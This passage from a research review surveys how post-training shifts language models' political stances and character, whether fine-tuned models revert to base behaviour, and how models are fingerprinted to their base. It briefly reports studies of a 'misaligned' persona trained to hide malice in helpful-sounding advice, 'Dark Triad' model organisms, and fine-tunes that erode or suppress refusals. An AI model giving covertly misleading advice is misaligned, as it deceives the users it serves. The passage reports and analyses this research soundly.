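In some experiments, researchers post-train copies of one base model on different ordinary datasets that were not designed to teach opinions or personality. In others, they first write a description of a character and then train the model toward it.

### Measuring a change of stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of four base models through post-training: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, climate action and the death penalty. They took the questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries and removed those that asked only for facts. For example, they would keep "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" but remove a question about the current immigration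 rate.

Each model answers each question five times. GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. Averaging these estimates over all of a model's answers on a topic gives its stance distribution for that topic. For example, if one of two answers on immigration scores 0.9 for support and 0.1 for neutral, and the other scores 0.3 for support, 0.6 for neutral and 0.1 for opposition, the stance distribution is 0.6 support, 0.35 neutral and 0.05 opposition. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 92 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93 percent of 25,000 answers.

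Two numbers describe how a stance changes during a phase of training:

drift magnitude = share of the stance at the end − share at the start

drift time = steps until the share nears its highest or lowest point / all steps in the phase

"Nears" here means coming within the 95 percent confidence interval of that point. A drift magnitude of 0.20 for support means support rose by 20 percentage points, and a drift time of 0.10 means the change was essentially over after a tenth of the training.

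### What two ordinary datasets did

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the base models separately on WildChat, a set of people's conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, and on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised the share of the time that the 3-billion-parameter Llama stayed neutral by 0.38. Alpaca raised that share by 0.01 and raised support by 0.15. Because both versions started from the same base, their neutral shares ended 0.37 apart.

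The models had largely copied the stances in their training data. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72 percent in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues classed 62 percent of a set of 500 neutral WildChat examples as refusals and 38 percent as balanced answers. Much of the measured neutrality is therefore refusal to answer, which a user would probably experience quite differently from a balanced answer.

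The change was also fast, with a drift time of 0.09 for the neutral share on WildChat. Training took about 6,000 steps and the researchers saved the model every 500, so the shift was nearly complete by about the first saved version and may have happened earlier.

Some of that early change may appear because fine-tuning teaches the model to answer questions, which reveals a leaning it already had from pretraining. The researchers prompted the base models with only the question and the word "Response:", which a base model may not treat as a request for an answer. Rozado found in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* that base models appeared neutral on political tests, but warned that their answers were often incoherent. Comparing the WildChat and Alpaca versions avoids this problem because both can answer questions. However, WildChat has more than five times as many examples, so the two versions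 differ in the amount of training they received as well as its content.

The experiment is also a small cross-tuning grid, since it trained two model families on the same two datasets. On immigration, the Llama and Qwen versions trained on WildChat both gave many neutral answers, and those trained on Alpaca both leaned toward support. The dataset therefore seems to matter more than the base for stances, whereas Itzhak and colleagues found that the base mattered somewhat more for cognitive biases. The two results are compatible because WildChat and Alpaca contain answers on the topics in the test, so a model can copy a stance directly, while few training examples show how to respond when an estimation question includes an irrelevant number.

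### The value gap

Next, Bhatia and colleagues ran preference optimization on the fine-tuned models. They used UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two public datasets of about 61,000 pairs each. The HH-RLHF pairs reflect judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They also compared three methods:

- PPO trains the model to score well with a reward model and penalizes it for moving far from its starting point.
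- DPO works directly from the pairs but measures its progress against the starting model.
- SimPO drops the starting model from the calculation and pushes the preferred answer ahead of the rejected one by a fixed margin.

They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no" change in values, and they explain it by the value gap, which is how far the preferred and rejected answers in a pair differ in stance. They measure it as the distance between the two answers' stance distributions:

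value gap = √[(difference in support)² + (difference in neutral)² + (difference in opposition)²]

If the preferred answer is 0.8 neutral, 0.1 support and 0.1 opposition, and the rejected one is 0.7 neutral, 0.1 support and 0.2 opposition, the gap is about 0.14. The gap reaches its maximum, 1.41, when one answer fully supports a topic and the other fully opposes it. In both public datasets, most pairs have a very small gap, and the preferred answer differs from the rejected one mainly in length, tone or style. Training on such a pair teaches the model to write more like the preferred answer but does little to change its position, because both answers take the same one.

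But "minimal" understates the results. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20. Support rose and neutrality fell in all nine combinations of the three topics and three methods in the same table. The smallest increase in support was 0.01, but SimPO's 0.27 is larger than the 0.15 shift that Bhatia and colleagues treat as a clear effect of Alpaca.

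### Preference data with a wide gap

Bhatia and colleagues tested whether preference optimization can change values when the data contain a clear signal. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics, then made two versions of the data, one with the supporting answers marked as preferred and one with the opposing answers. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama after SFT on WildChat.

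| Topic | Method | Change in support when supporting answers are preferred | Change in opposition when opposing answers are preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| | DPO | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| | SimPO | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| | DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| | SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Climate action | PPO | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| | DPO | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| | SimPO | 0.24 | 0.02 |

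DPO turned one fine-tuned model into two assistants that almost always take opposite sides on abortion. This took fewer than 10,000 preference pairs, so a developer can change an assistant's stances a great deal late in post-training.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences between methods to their formulas. PPO penalizes departures from the starting model, and SimPO stops adjusting the model once it favors the preferred answer strongly enough. But they ran PPO and SimPO with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) one-twentieth of DPO's. Some of DPO's greater effect may come from its higher learning rate. The rates follow common practice for each method, but they make the comparison uneven.

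The value gap doesn't fully explain the results either. PPO increased support more with ordinary UltraFeedback pairs (0.05 on abortion, 0.11 on immigration and 0.20 on climate action) than with synthetic pairs that favored support. UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs, so PPO had longer to change the model. The value gap best explains the results for DPO, which changed support by at most 0.07 with UltraFeedback and at least 0.44 with the synthetic pairs on the same topics.

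PPO also preserved stances only in the models already trained on WildChat. In models trained on Alpaca, PPO with a preference for opposing answers raised opposition by 0.35 on abortion, 0.37 on immigration and 0.42 on climate action. The paper prints identical magnitudes for Llama and Qwen, so one set is probably a copying error, and it is unclear which model these figures describe.

The base model still made a difference under identical training. After SFT on WildChat and DPO favoring opposing answers, opposition to climate action rose by 0.57 in the Llama model but by only 0.08 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which mostly moved from support to neutrality. On immigration, the increases were 0.46 and 0.16. When DPO favored supporting answers, the two models changed by nearly the same amount on immigration (0.53 and 0.56). Two developers with different base models could therefore get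 more similar assistants by training with the models' existing leaning than by training against it.

Some of the stance labels look unreliable. When the preferred answers opposed racism, DPO increased the share of answers labeled as supporting the topic by 0.18 in Llama and 0.17 in Qwen. GPT-4o received the topic only as "racism", and it may have labeled some answers as support because they supported action against racism. This problem is less likely with topics such as abortion, where support and opposition have obvious meanings.

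### Training a character on purpose

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the first open version of the character training that companies use. The five Llama assistants that declined to help someone buy steroids, each in a different tone, came from this study. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B for each of 11 personas. Eight personas mainly concern manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three concern values. The "flourishing" persona puts the good of humanity first, the "loving" one cares deeply for all living beings, and the "misaligned" one hides malice in advice that sounds helpful.

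The training has three steps:

1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then treats the larger model's answers as preferred and the smaller model's own answers as rejected.
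3. The resulting model writes about itself. It produces 10,000 reflections, such as a diary entry or a biography of itself, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then run SFT on all of this text.

The third step is meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. For example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant expanded its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The two training steps use about 14 million tokens on average, compared with trillions in pretraining.

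Later work suggests that both the constitution's wording and the amount of training matter. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends constitutions that describe who the model is. Under the persona selection model, "I am risk-averse" is evidence about the character, whereas a rule for a given situation applies only to that situation. The paper's Gemma model improved only after training on more than about 2 million tokens, so a study that stopped earlier could have wrongly concluded that character training doesn't work on Gemma.

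### What the models prefer to be

Questionnaires measure an assistant's character poorly, because what a model reports about itself often differs from how people perceive it. Maiya and colleagues instead gave the model two traits from a list of 144, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to choose one to adopt without saying which. The model then replied to a real user's message, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had chosen. After 25,000 such choices, the researchers gave every trait an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a trait with a score of 1,200 should be chosen over one with a score of 1,000 about 76 percent of the time.

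Before character training, Qwen favored traits such as methodical and formal, Llama more often chose to be colloquial, and Gemma leaned toward excitable, enthusiastic and even anxious. Training made the models choose the desired traits more often and their opposites less often, although the constitutions describe only desired behavior. Both the flourishing and loving personas made Llama less likely to choose arrogance. The flourishing version favored ethics more and sycophancy less, while the loving version became gentler and more contemplative. The scores also spread out, which means the models' preferences became stronger.

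Maiya and colleagues then tested whether the new character would persist despite attempts to remove it. They compared character training with two methods that take less compute, a system prompt containing the constitution and steering toward the persona. For the main test, they added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 prompts and trained a classifier to identify which of the 11 personas had written each answer. Models with only a system prompt often fell back to the generic helpful assistant. Steering worked well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen, and character training had the highest average score across the models.

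In a further test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the character-trained model continued after "Tell me more". The first two rows of the table show how well the classifier recognized the persona in the continuation, from 0 to 1. The last two rows show how often GLM 4.5 Air judged the character-trained model's answer more coherent than the alternative.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
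|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognized after DPO alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognized after all the training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than a system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

These results show that a small amount of late training can replace the manner a developer gave its assistant. The coherence figures are weaker evidence than the others, because GLM 4.5 Air also wrote the preferred answers for DPO and may rate text like its own more highly. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

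### Does one persona come out alike on three models?

Character training on the loving constitution made the three companies' assistants much more alike in the traits they preferred. The average correlation between their rankings of the 144 traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

But all three students learned from the same teacher and answered many of the same prompts, so they may have converged on GLM 4.5 Air's idea of a loving assistant. Companies that each used their own teacher might get less similar results. The ranking is also weak evidence about how models express traits, since two models can both prefer "gentle" to "arrogant" and still show gentleness in different ways. Maiya and colleagues had to train a separate persona classifier for each model because they found that the models expressed the traits differently.

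Training on the misaligned persona's constitution left Llama, Gemma and Qwen with similar scores on one test and quite different scores on another. The constitution encourages plausible but misleading advice, so the models should get more questions wrong. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama's score fell from 67 to 54 percent and Gemma's from 61 to 57, but Qwen's barely changed, from 74.1 to 73.5. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, all three scores fell from between 44 and 55 percent to between 34 and 36.

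All three models were the instruction-tuned versions that their developers had released, so their initial differences came from some mixture of pretraining and earlier post-training. The study shows that later training can override much of their combined effect, but it can't show which of the two was harder to override.

### How widely fine-tunes of one model spread

Many developers fine-tune the same model for their own purposes. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 public derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Comparing the personality or values of hundreds of these derivatives would show how much ordinary post-training choices can make models with the same starting point differ, but the available comparisons are smaller and mostly concern safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* evaluated 14 models from two lineages and deliberately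 included some that their makers had trained to be unsafe, so its sample doesn't represent typical fine-tunes.

*SafeTune* (2026) fine-tuned several instruction-tuned models on harmless data from different fields and scored them on seven tests of refusal. Fifteen of the 16 resulting models refused less than the model they started from. The size of the drop depended on both the starting model and the field, so the field alone was not enough to predict it.

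*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) compared community fine-tunes of several models with the instruction-tuned releases they came from and found that some had become safer and others more toxic, in no predictable pattern. The cause of these differences is hard to establish because the researchers couldn't see exactly how the community developers had trained their models.

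Part of the spread is also noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on equal amounts of two instruction datasets after removing safety questions. Trivial changes to the set-up produced surprisingly large differences in safety scores. A single fine-tuned model may therefore look unusually safe or unsafe by chance, as with the random seeds in the cross-tuning experiments.

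The content of further training can still matter much more than the fact that it took place. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. Harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, a far larger change than correct advice caused.

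Fine-tuning can move a model's political scores a lot even when it has no political aim. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) used 8 Values, a quiz that gives four scores, including one for equality. Fine-tuning a Mistral model on the study's control data moved its equality score by 18 to 21 points when the task was conversation, question answering or summarization, but by only half a point when the task was classification. Fine-tunes of one model can therefore end up about 20 points apart on a political axis because their developers chose different kinds of task. However, a quiz with fixed answers measures only which option a model picks, and Rozado's warning about incoherent answers also applies here.

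Ordinary data seem to affect personality less. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) trained models on text from different fields and gave them a personality test. The scores it highlights include 2.93 for conscientiousness in one model, 3.14 for agreeableness in another and 2.99 for extraversion, all close to 3. The study calls the agreeable model a "Polite Lecturer", which makes a small difference sound larger.

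### Deliberate training and ordinary recipes

Deliberate training produces much larger differences in personality. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow data meant to produce three antisocial traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). Differences between models explained 65 percent of the variance in the combined score for these traits, and between 28 and 83 percent across all the study's measures. Those shares may include differences that existed between the models before fine-tuning. They also come partly from questionnaires, and a model can learn to describe itself as ruthless without acting that way, although the study also found shifts in moral decisions.

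Ordinary post-training also changes a base model's personality, but it tends to push different models in the same direction. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a base version of Google's PaLM gave nearly uniform scores on two personality questionnaires. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral (a Mistral model) scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and lower on neuroticism. Most people would want these traits in an assistant, and training on helpful answers would encourage them no matter who collected the data.

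The same seems true of political consistency. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* gave base and instruction-tuned models 46 policy questions from a survey of American voters. The Llama 3.1 70B base model chose the conservative answer 26 percent of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 17 percent. Every instruction-tuned model answered about as consistently as a strong partisan, while the base models were no more consistent than the median voter.

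Post-training can make two assistants from one base model very different, but they may not differ that much if their developers use similar helpfulness data. Stances are a partial exception, since the same model developed different leanings when trained on WildChat and on Alpaca, although neither dataset was designed to instill any. How much commercial assistants differ therefore depends heavily on how much effort each company puts into shaping its assistant's character.

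Anthropic says that Claude 3 was the first model for which it added character training. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, has described the method as a variant of constitutional AI, in which a model's own judgments, based on written principles, replace human ratings. Researchers write a list of traits, and the model generates user messages relevant to each trait, answers them and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. Maiya and colleagues use a similar method, except that a different model writes the preferred answers.

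In Interconnects' *Character training*, Lambert describes what such work can do to a finished product. He found the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in February 2025 chattier and funnier, with more emojis and more references to past conversations. He called it the biggest subjective change he had felt between intermediate versions of any company's model. This is one experienced user's impression, and OpenAI published almost nothing about what it had changed. Some of the difference, such as the references to past conversations, may come from the product rather than the model's training. The update kept the name GPT-4o, which suggests but doesn't establish that OpenAI started from the same base model.

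## What survives of the base model, and how easily post-training is undone

If a small amount of character training can change an assistant's manner, a little more training can presumably change it back, and the assistant may still retain the base model's behavior. Some researchers test this by training finished models further and checking whether they behave more like the base model again. Others look for traces that identify which base model an assistant came from.

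### The compression argument for elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, introduced the term elasticity for a post-trained model's tendency to slip back toward its pretraining behavior when it is fine-tuned again. They describe two effects, resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behavior during post-training. Rebound means that the further post-training has moved a model, the faster it returns when it is trained in the opposite direction.

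Their explanation treats a language model as a compression program. A model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits, because a token that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A token takes 1 bit at probability 1/2 and 3 bits at probability 1/8. Training reduces the number of bits needed, so a model's compression rate on a dataset (compressed length divided by original length) measures how well it has learned that dataset.

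Suppose that a model of limited size has to compress a very large pretraining set, a much smaller alignment set (their name for post-training data) and an even smaller set of new fine-tuning data. Fitting the largest set well saves the most bits overall. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that gives resources to its metropolis before its villages. Their theorem describes what happens as the new dataset grows:

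rate of change on the alignment set ≈ constant × k × rate of change on the pretraining set,

where k is the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, k is about 135, so new data should disturb what the model learned in post-training roughly 135 times as fast as what it learned in pretraining, give or take the constant. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to two springs joined end to end. If one spring is 135 times as stiff as the other, a pull that stretches the loose one by 13.5 centimeters stretches the stiff one by a millimeter.

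The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The model compresses all three datasets at once. Real models learn from them in sequence and don't see the pretraining text again during fine-tuning, so the latest data may matter more than its size suggests.
- The datasets are independent, and the frequencies of their sequences follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are common and most are rare. This distribution has the same parameters for every dataset, although web text and assistant conversations probably differ a lot. Ji and colleagues call this specification their main theoretical limitation.
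- The vocabulary has only two tokens, and the model learns every pattern perfectly up to a certain length, which increases with the size of the model.
- The new dataset is far smaller than the alignment set.

The direction of the effect is also unclear. The theorem uses a normalized compression rate, defined as a fixed number minus the compression rate. Because a lower compression rate is better, a higher normalized rate should mean better compression, but Ji and colleagues interpret it as worse. Even on their interpretation, the theorem shows only that a model would lose its fit to the alignment data faster than its fit to the pretraining data. The model's behavior could move somewhere new instead of returning to the base model's behavior. The theorem is therefore better treated as a hypothesis than as proof, and the case for elasticity depends on experiments.

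### Training forward and backward

To test whether models resist post-training, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets, which covered general instructions, common misconceptions and safety. They saved a version of the model after each third of the data. Each version then answered new prompts, and its answers were used to train the other versions. Training version 1 on version 2's answers moves version 1 forward, while training version 2 on version 1's answers moves version 2 back toward the base model. If models resist post-training, moving back should be easier and give a lower training loss, which measures prediction error.

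Moving back gave a lower loss than moving forward in all 27 comparisons, but the gap varied widely. Between versions 2 and 3 of Llama 3 8B on general instructions, the loss was 0.227 going back and 0.323 going forward. Between the same versions of Llama 2 7B on misconceptions, it was 0.1719 going back and 0.1721 going forward. The gap was below 0.01 in ten comparisons.

A result this consistent is unlikely to be chance, but resistance is not the only possible explanation. Training loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so if the earlier version writes simpler or more repetitive answers, those would be easier to learn from any starting point. The models also returned only to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, never to the base model.

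To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They ran a similar test with safety data. Models with more positive training wrote more positive text at first but changed faster once the negative training began, before slowing and leveling off. They attribute the fast change to rebound and the leveling off to resistance, because by then the model was close to its pretraining behavior. The pattern was stronger in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, from later in pretraining.

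These results don't establish a pull toward the base model. Negative reviews teach a model to write negatively whether or not elasticity exists, and larger or longer-trained models may learn faster from a few examples. The pattern also appeared when the researchers reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first, which fits either explanation. Neither explains why models with more positive training ended up with lower scores than the others after the negative training. If elasticity were pulling them back toward the same base model, they should have ended up with similar scores.

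### Further training on ordinary data

A better test is to fine-tune a finished assistant on ordinary data and measure whether it ends up closer to its base model or to the assistant it was before. Further fine-tuning can weaken safety behavior even when the data is harmless, but that alone doesn't show whether the model is moving back toward its base model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work on elasticity and made this comparison for two assistants, fine-tuning them on 3,000 randomly chosen examples from Dolly, a public set of everyday instructions. The table shows the KL divergence, which measures how much two models' predictions differ and is 0 if they are identical.

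| Assistant | Distance from its base model afterwards | Distance from the original assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.23 |

After the fine-tuning, Llama was still five times closer to the original assistant than to its base model, while Qwen was somewhat closer to its base model. The comparison doesn't include each assistant's distance from its base model before the fine-tuning, so it is unclear how far either one moved back. Bach and colleagues also note that the examples requiring the largest changes tended to have terse answers, whereas the assistants' own answers were verbose. Learning to be terse could by itself move an assistant closer to its base model.

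Bach and colleagues also looked for more direct evidence of elasticity by checking whether the training updates pointed from the assistant's weights back toward the base model's. The updates overlapped modestly with that direction in parts of the final layer and not at all in the middle layers, and they call this evidence preliminary.

The lack of reversion in *Alignment Pretraining* is weak evidence against elasticity because post-training had barely changed the tested behavior in most of the paper's models. Researchers can readily reverse post-training with data chosen for the purpose, but the evidence that ordinary fine-tuning returns a model to its base behavior is mixed.

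### Matching assistants to their base models

An assistant may carry traces of where it came from even if it never returns to its base model's behavior. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, looked for such traces in the activations associated with refusal. As with persona vectors, they subtracted a model's average activations on one set of prompts (about 5,000 harmless ones) from its average on another (about 5,000 harmful ones). They combined the results from the middle 90 percent of the layers into one vector per model. Then they compared the vectors of 76 derived models, including compressed copies, fine-tunes and merges of several models, with those of the six model families they came from. The method matched all 76 to the right family.

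The result is limited evidence about base models because the six parents were already post-trained. For example, the Llama parent was Meta's Instruct release, so the trace could come from Meta's post-training as well as its pretraining. In that case, the study is evidence that post-training lasts. The average cosine similarity between the refusal vectors of fine-tunes and their parent was 0.68 to 0.93, depending on the family, so ordinary fine-tuning left much of the refusal vector in place.

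The study includes R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's base model on R1's output, without Meta's post-training. Its refusal vector still had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.63 with those of four models derived from Meta's Instruct version, excluding one that its developers had heavily pruned. The similarity between independently trained models never exceeded 0.03, so the shared base model probably explains much of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's similarity to the Instruct-derived models.

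Two separately trained models could refuse exactly the same requests and still have unrelated refusal vectors, because the internal features of one have no fixed correspondence to those of the other. The near-zero figures for unrelated models therefore don't show that those models refuse in different ways. The method identifies inherited weights but reveals little about how similarly two assistants behave.

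Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, compared predictions instead. They gave 32 models 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and recorded the 20 tokens each model ranked highest, as read from a layer near its output. To measure the similarity of two lists, they divided the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens across both lists, then averaged the result over all the prompts. For example, two lists with ten tokens in common contain 30 distinct tokens, so their similarity is 0.33.

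They then tried to find the base models of five models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, with 33 candidates for each. The true base model came first or second every time. A random guess would put it in the top two about 6 percent of the time. But it came first in only one case:

| DeepSeek model | Most similar candidate | Similarity | Similarity to the true base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | Instruct version of the same base | 0.58 | 0.57 |
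| Llama 8B | Instruct version of the same base | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 7B | The true base | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 14B | DeepSeek's Qwen 32B | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 1.5B | A later, smaller Qwen model | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The method finds the right group of related models but often can't distinguish a parent from a close relative. The similarities also suggest that how much of the base model survives depends on who does the post-training and how. Alibaba's own Instruct models had similarities of 0.76 and 0.81 to their base models at two sizes. DeepSeek's models ranged from 0.26 to 0.57, and the lowest is close to the 0.22 average for models with no known relationship.

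Some of the similarity comes from training text rather than inherited weights. Pythia models of different sizes share no weights but learned from identical data, and their similarity averaged 0.48, compared with 0.39 for three DeepSeek models and their base models. After 0.7 percent of pretraining, two Pythia models already overlapped clearly, although they could answer almost none of the factual prompts.

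Wu and colleagues also compared base models from different projects, whose similarity averaged only 0.23. By this measure, base models from different developers are much less alike than a Qwen base model and its own assistant, even though they all learn in large part from web text. The figure may be too low, because developers split words into tokens differently, which can cause the method to miss matches.

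### Telling models apart by their writing

Users can't see a model's activation vectors or lists of probabilities, so researchers have also tested whether its origin shows in its text. *Natural Fingerprints* trained a classifier on up to a million texts from each of six developers' base models. The classifier identified the source 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent by chance. Some of the strongest clues were leftovers from data preparation. Heading marks pointed to Mistral, the word "Tags" to Llama 2, and masked personal details such as "XXXX" to the Japanese model Sarashina2.

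*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* also tested whether fine-tuned models remain distinguishable when their base models are nearly the same. The researchers separately pretrained three 1-billion-parameter models on the same data, then fine-tuned all three on Alpaca with the examples in the same order. Classifiers identified which model wrote a text 38.4 percent of the time using word counts and 40.8 percent of the time using a neural network, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

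Separate pretraining therefore left a detectable but tiny trace after fine-tuning, no larger than the effect of shuffling the fine-tuning data. When the researchers started from one base model and changed only the order of the Alpaca examples, the classifiers reached 39.9 and 40.3 percent. The base models had seen only 100 billion tokens. Such differences shrink with longer pretraining, so the trace might be even weaker in a commercial model.

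Released assistants from the same family are harder to tell apart than those from different companies. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that identifies models from their responses to 799 prompts, using evidence such as formatting, word choice and embeddings. For six pairs of Llama models, the classifier picked the right one 61 to 72 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). With one model from each of eight families, it was right 81 percent of the time (chance is 12.5 percent). The study reports that fine-tuned versions of a single model remain distinguishable.

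These family resemblances can't be credited to the base models alone, because Llama models also share a developer and much of their post-training. Models with a shared origin can also write differently. Modarres and colleagues compared Mistral's NeMo 12B with Minitron 8B, a smaller model distilled from it, and could tell which model had written a text 99.6 percent of the time, or 99.3 percent using only length, layout and punctuation.

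### Whether a trace affects character

A classifier can detect a difference that has no effect on an assistant's character. If one model writes "however" slightly more often than another, the two can be told apart given enough text, but most users wouldn't notice. In the *Natural Fingerprints* experiments, which used identical pretraining data, a classifier based on simple word counts worked almost as well as a neural network when the models differed only in random seed. The researchers conclude that the models differ mostly in how often they use particular words, and that this is unlikely to cause significant practical problems.

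Wu and colleagues found Qwen 2.5 7B and its Instruct version very similar, at 0.76 on their measure, although only the Instruct version reliably answers questions. Their prompts were sentence openings without the markers that identify a conversation, so they tested the Instruct model in the setting where it would act most like its base model. High similarity on such prompts doesn't mean that two models would respond to a user in the same way.

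A trace can also outlast the behavior it came from. Xu and Sheng tested two Llama models that other developers had altered to suppress refusals. The models' refusal vectors still had similarities of 0.47 and 0.50, far above those of unrelated models. Inferring from the vectors that these models refuse harmful requests would have been wrong.

Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RAFP*, deliberately look for traces in places that ordinary use never reaches. They search for strings of near-random tokens to which a model gives a fixed, unusual response. Fine-tuning data almost never contains anything like these strings, so the response should survive. For one training update on n examples, they derive a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

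change in log-probability ≤ η L² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × √(2 ln(2/δ)/n)] + smaller terms.

Here η is the learning rate, L is the largest possible gradient (a measure of how strongly one example can push the weights) and ρ is the share of fine-tuning prompts that are as rare as the test string. The bracket equals 1 if every prompt is that rare. If none are and n is 10,000, it is about 0.03 with 95 percent confidence. The limit covers only a single update, and the proof assumes that the effects of ordinary examples on the rare response roughly cancel. Still, Tsai and colleagues report that nearly all their test responses survived common modifications. Such a response proves where a model came from without affecting any conversation a person is likely to have with it.

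A difference that researchers can't find in a finished model may still matter later. Lu and colleagues' copies, for example, refused about equally after SFT but diverged under DPO. Lineage tests therefore can't settle how much of an assistant's character comes from its base model. Experiments that measure the behavior itself provide better evidence. Huang and Cai, for example, found that a model's general tendency to give way to users was mostly set before post-training.

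### Easy to reverse does not mean small

Researchers often call post-training shallow, which can mean that a small amount of further training would undo it. Post-training that is easy to undo can still change an assistant a lot. In the rebound experiments by Ji and colleagues, the models with the most positive training wrote the most positive text before the researchers reversed it. These models changed the most, and their change was also the easiest to undo.

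System prompts are an extreme case, because they can change the tone of every answer, yet a developer can undo them completely by deleting them. Preference optimization can have a similarly large effect. Bhatia and colleagues used it to train two assistants to take opposite sides on abortion. Another round of training might well reverse their positions, but people talking to the two assistants would still find them very different.

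The superficial alignment hypothesis is a separate claim, because it concerns a model's knowledge and not how easily further training undoes post-training.

Conversely, a durable difference can be small. The trace of separate pretraining in *Natural Fingerprints* survived fine-tuning but raised a classifier's accuracy only five to seven points above chance. A user would be much more likely to notice the difference in neutrality on immigration between two models fine-tuned from the same base, one on WildChat and the other on Alpaca.

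People who talk to ChatGPT or Claude can't retrain it, so its character is just as distinct to them even if its post-training would be easy to reverse. Reversibility matters more to companies that build on open models, because their own fine-tuning may remove some of the character the original developer gave the assistant.

Elasticity also implies that if two assistants have similar base models and both slip back toward them, fine-tuning both on the same ordinary data should make them more alike. Ji and colleagues compared models only within a lineage, so their results don't test this. Bach and colleagues' figures suggest the effect would vary, because Llama kept most of its assistant behavior after ordinary fine-tuning while Qwen ended up closer to its base model. Even if both assistants returned fully to their base models, they would be only as similar as those base models are.

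## Where in post-training the variety of answers shrinks

Post-trained models usually give less varied answers than their base models, and researchers have disagreed about which stage of post-training causes the loss. Several later papers trace the debate to a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues. One of them, *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reports the study's finding that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback were less diverse than models that had only had supervised fine-tuning (SFT). According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), Kirk and colleagues found this loss in summarization but no meaningful difference in instruction following. Later studies blamed direct preference optimization (DPO) for the loss in storytelling and SFT for the loss in reasoning. They used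 different models and different data, so differences in the data could explain why they blamed different stages.

All this work concerns within-model diversity and leaves open whether models grow more alike.

### Three routes from one base model

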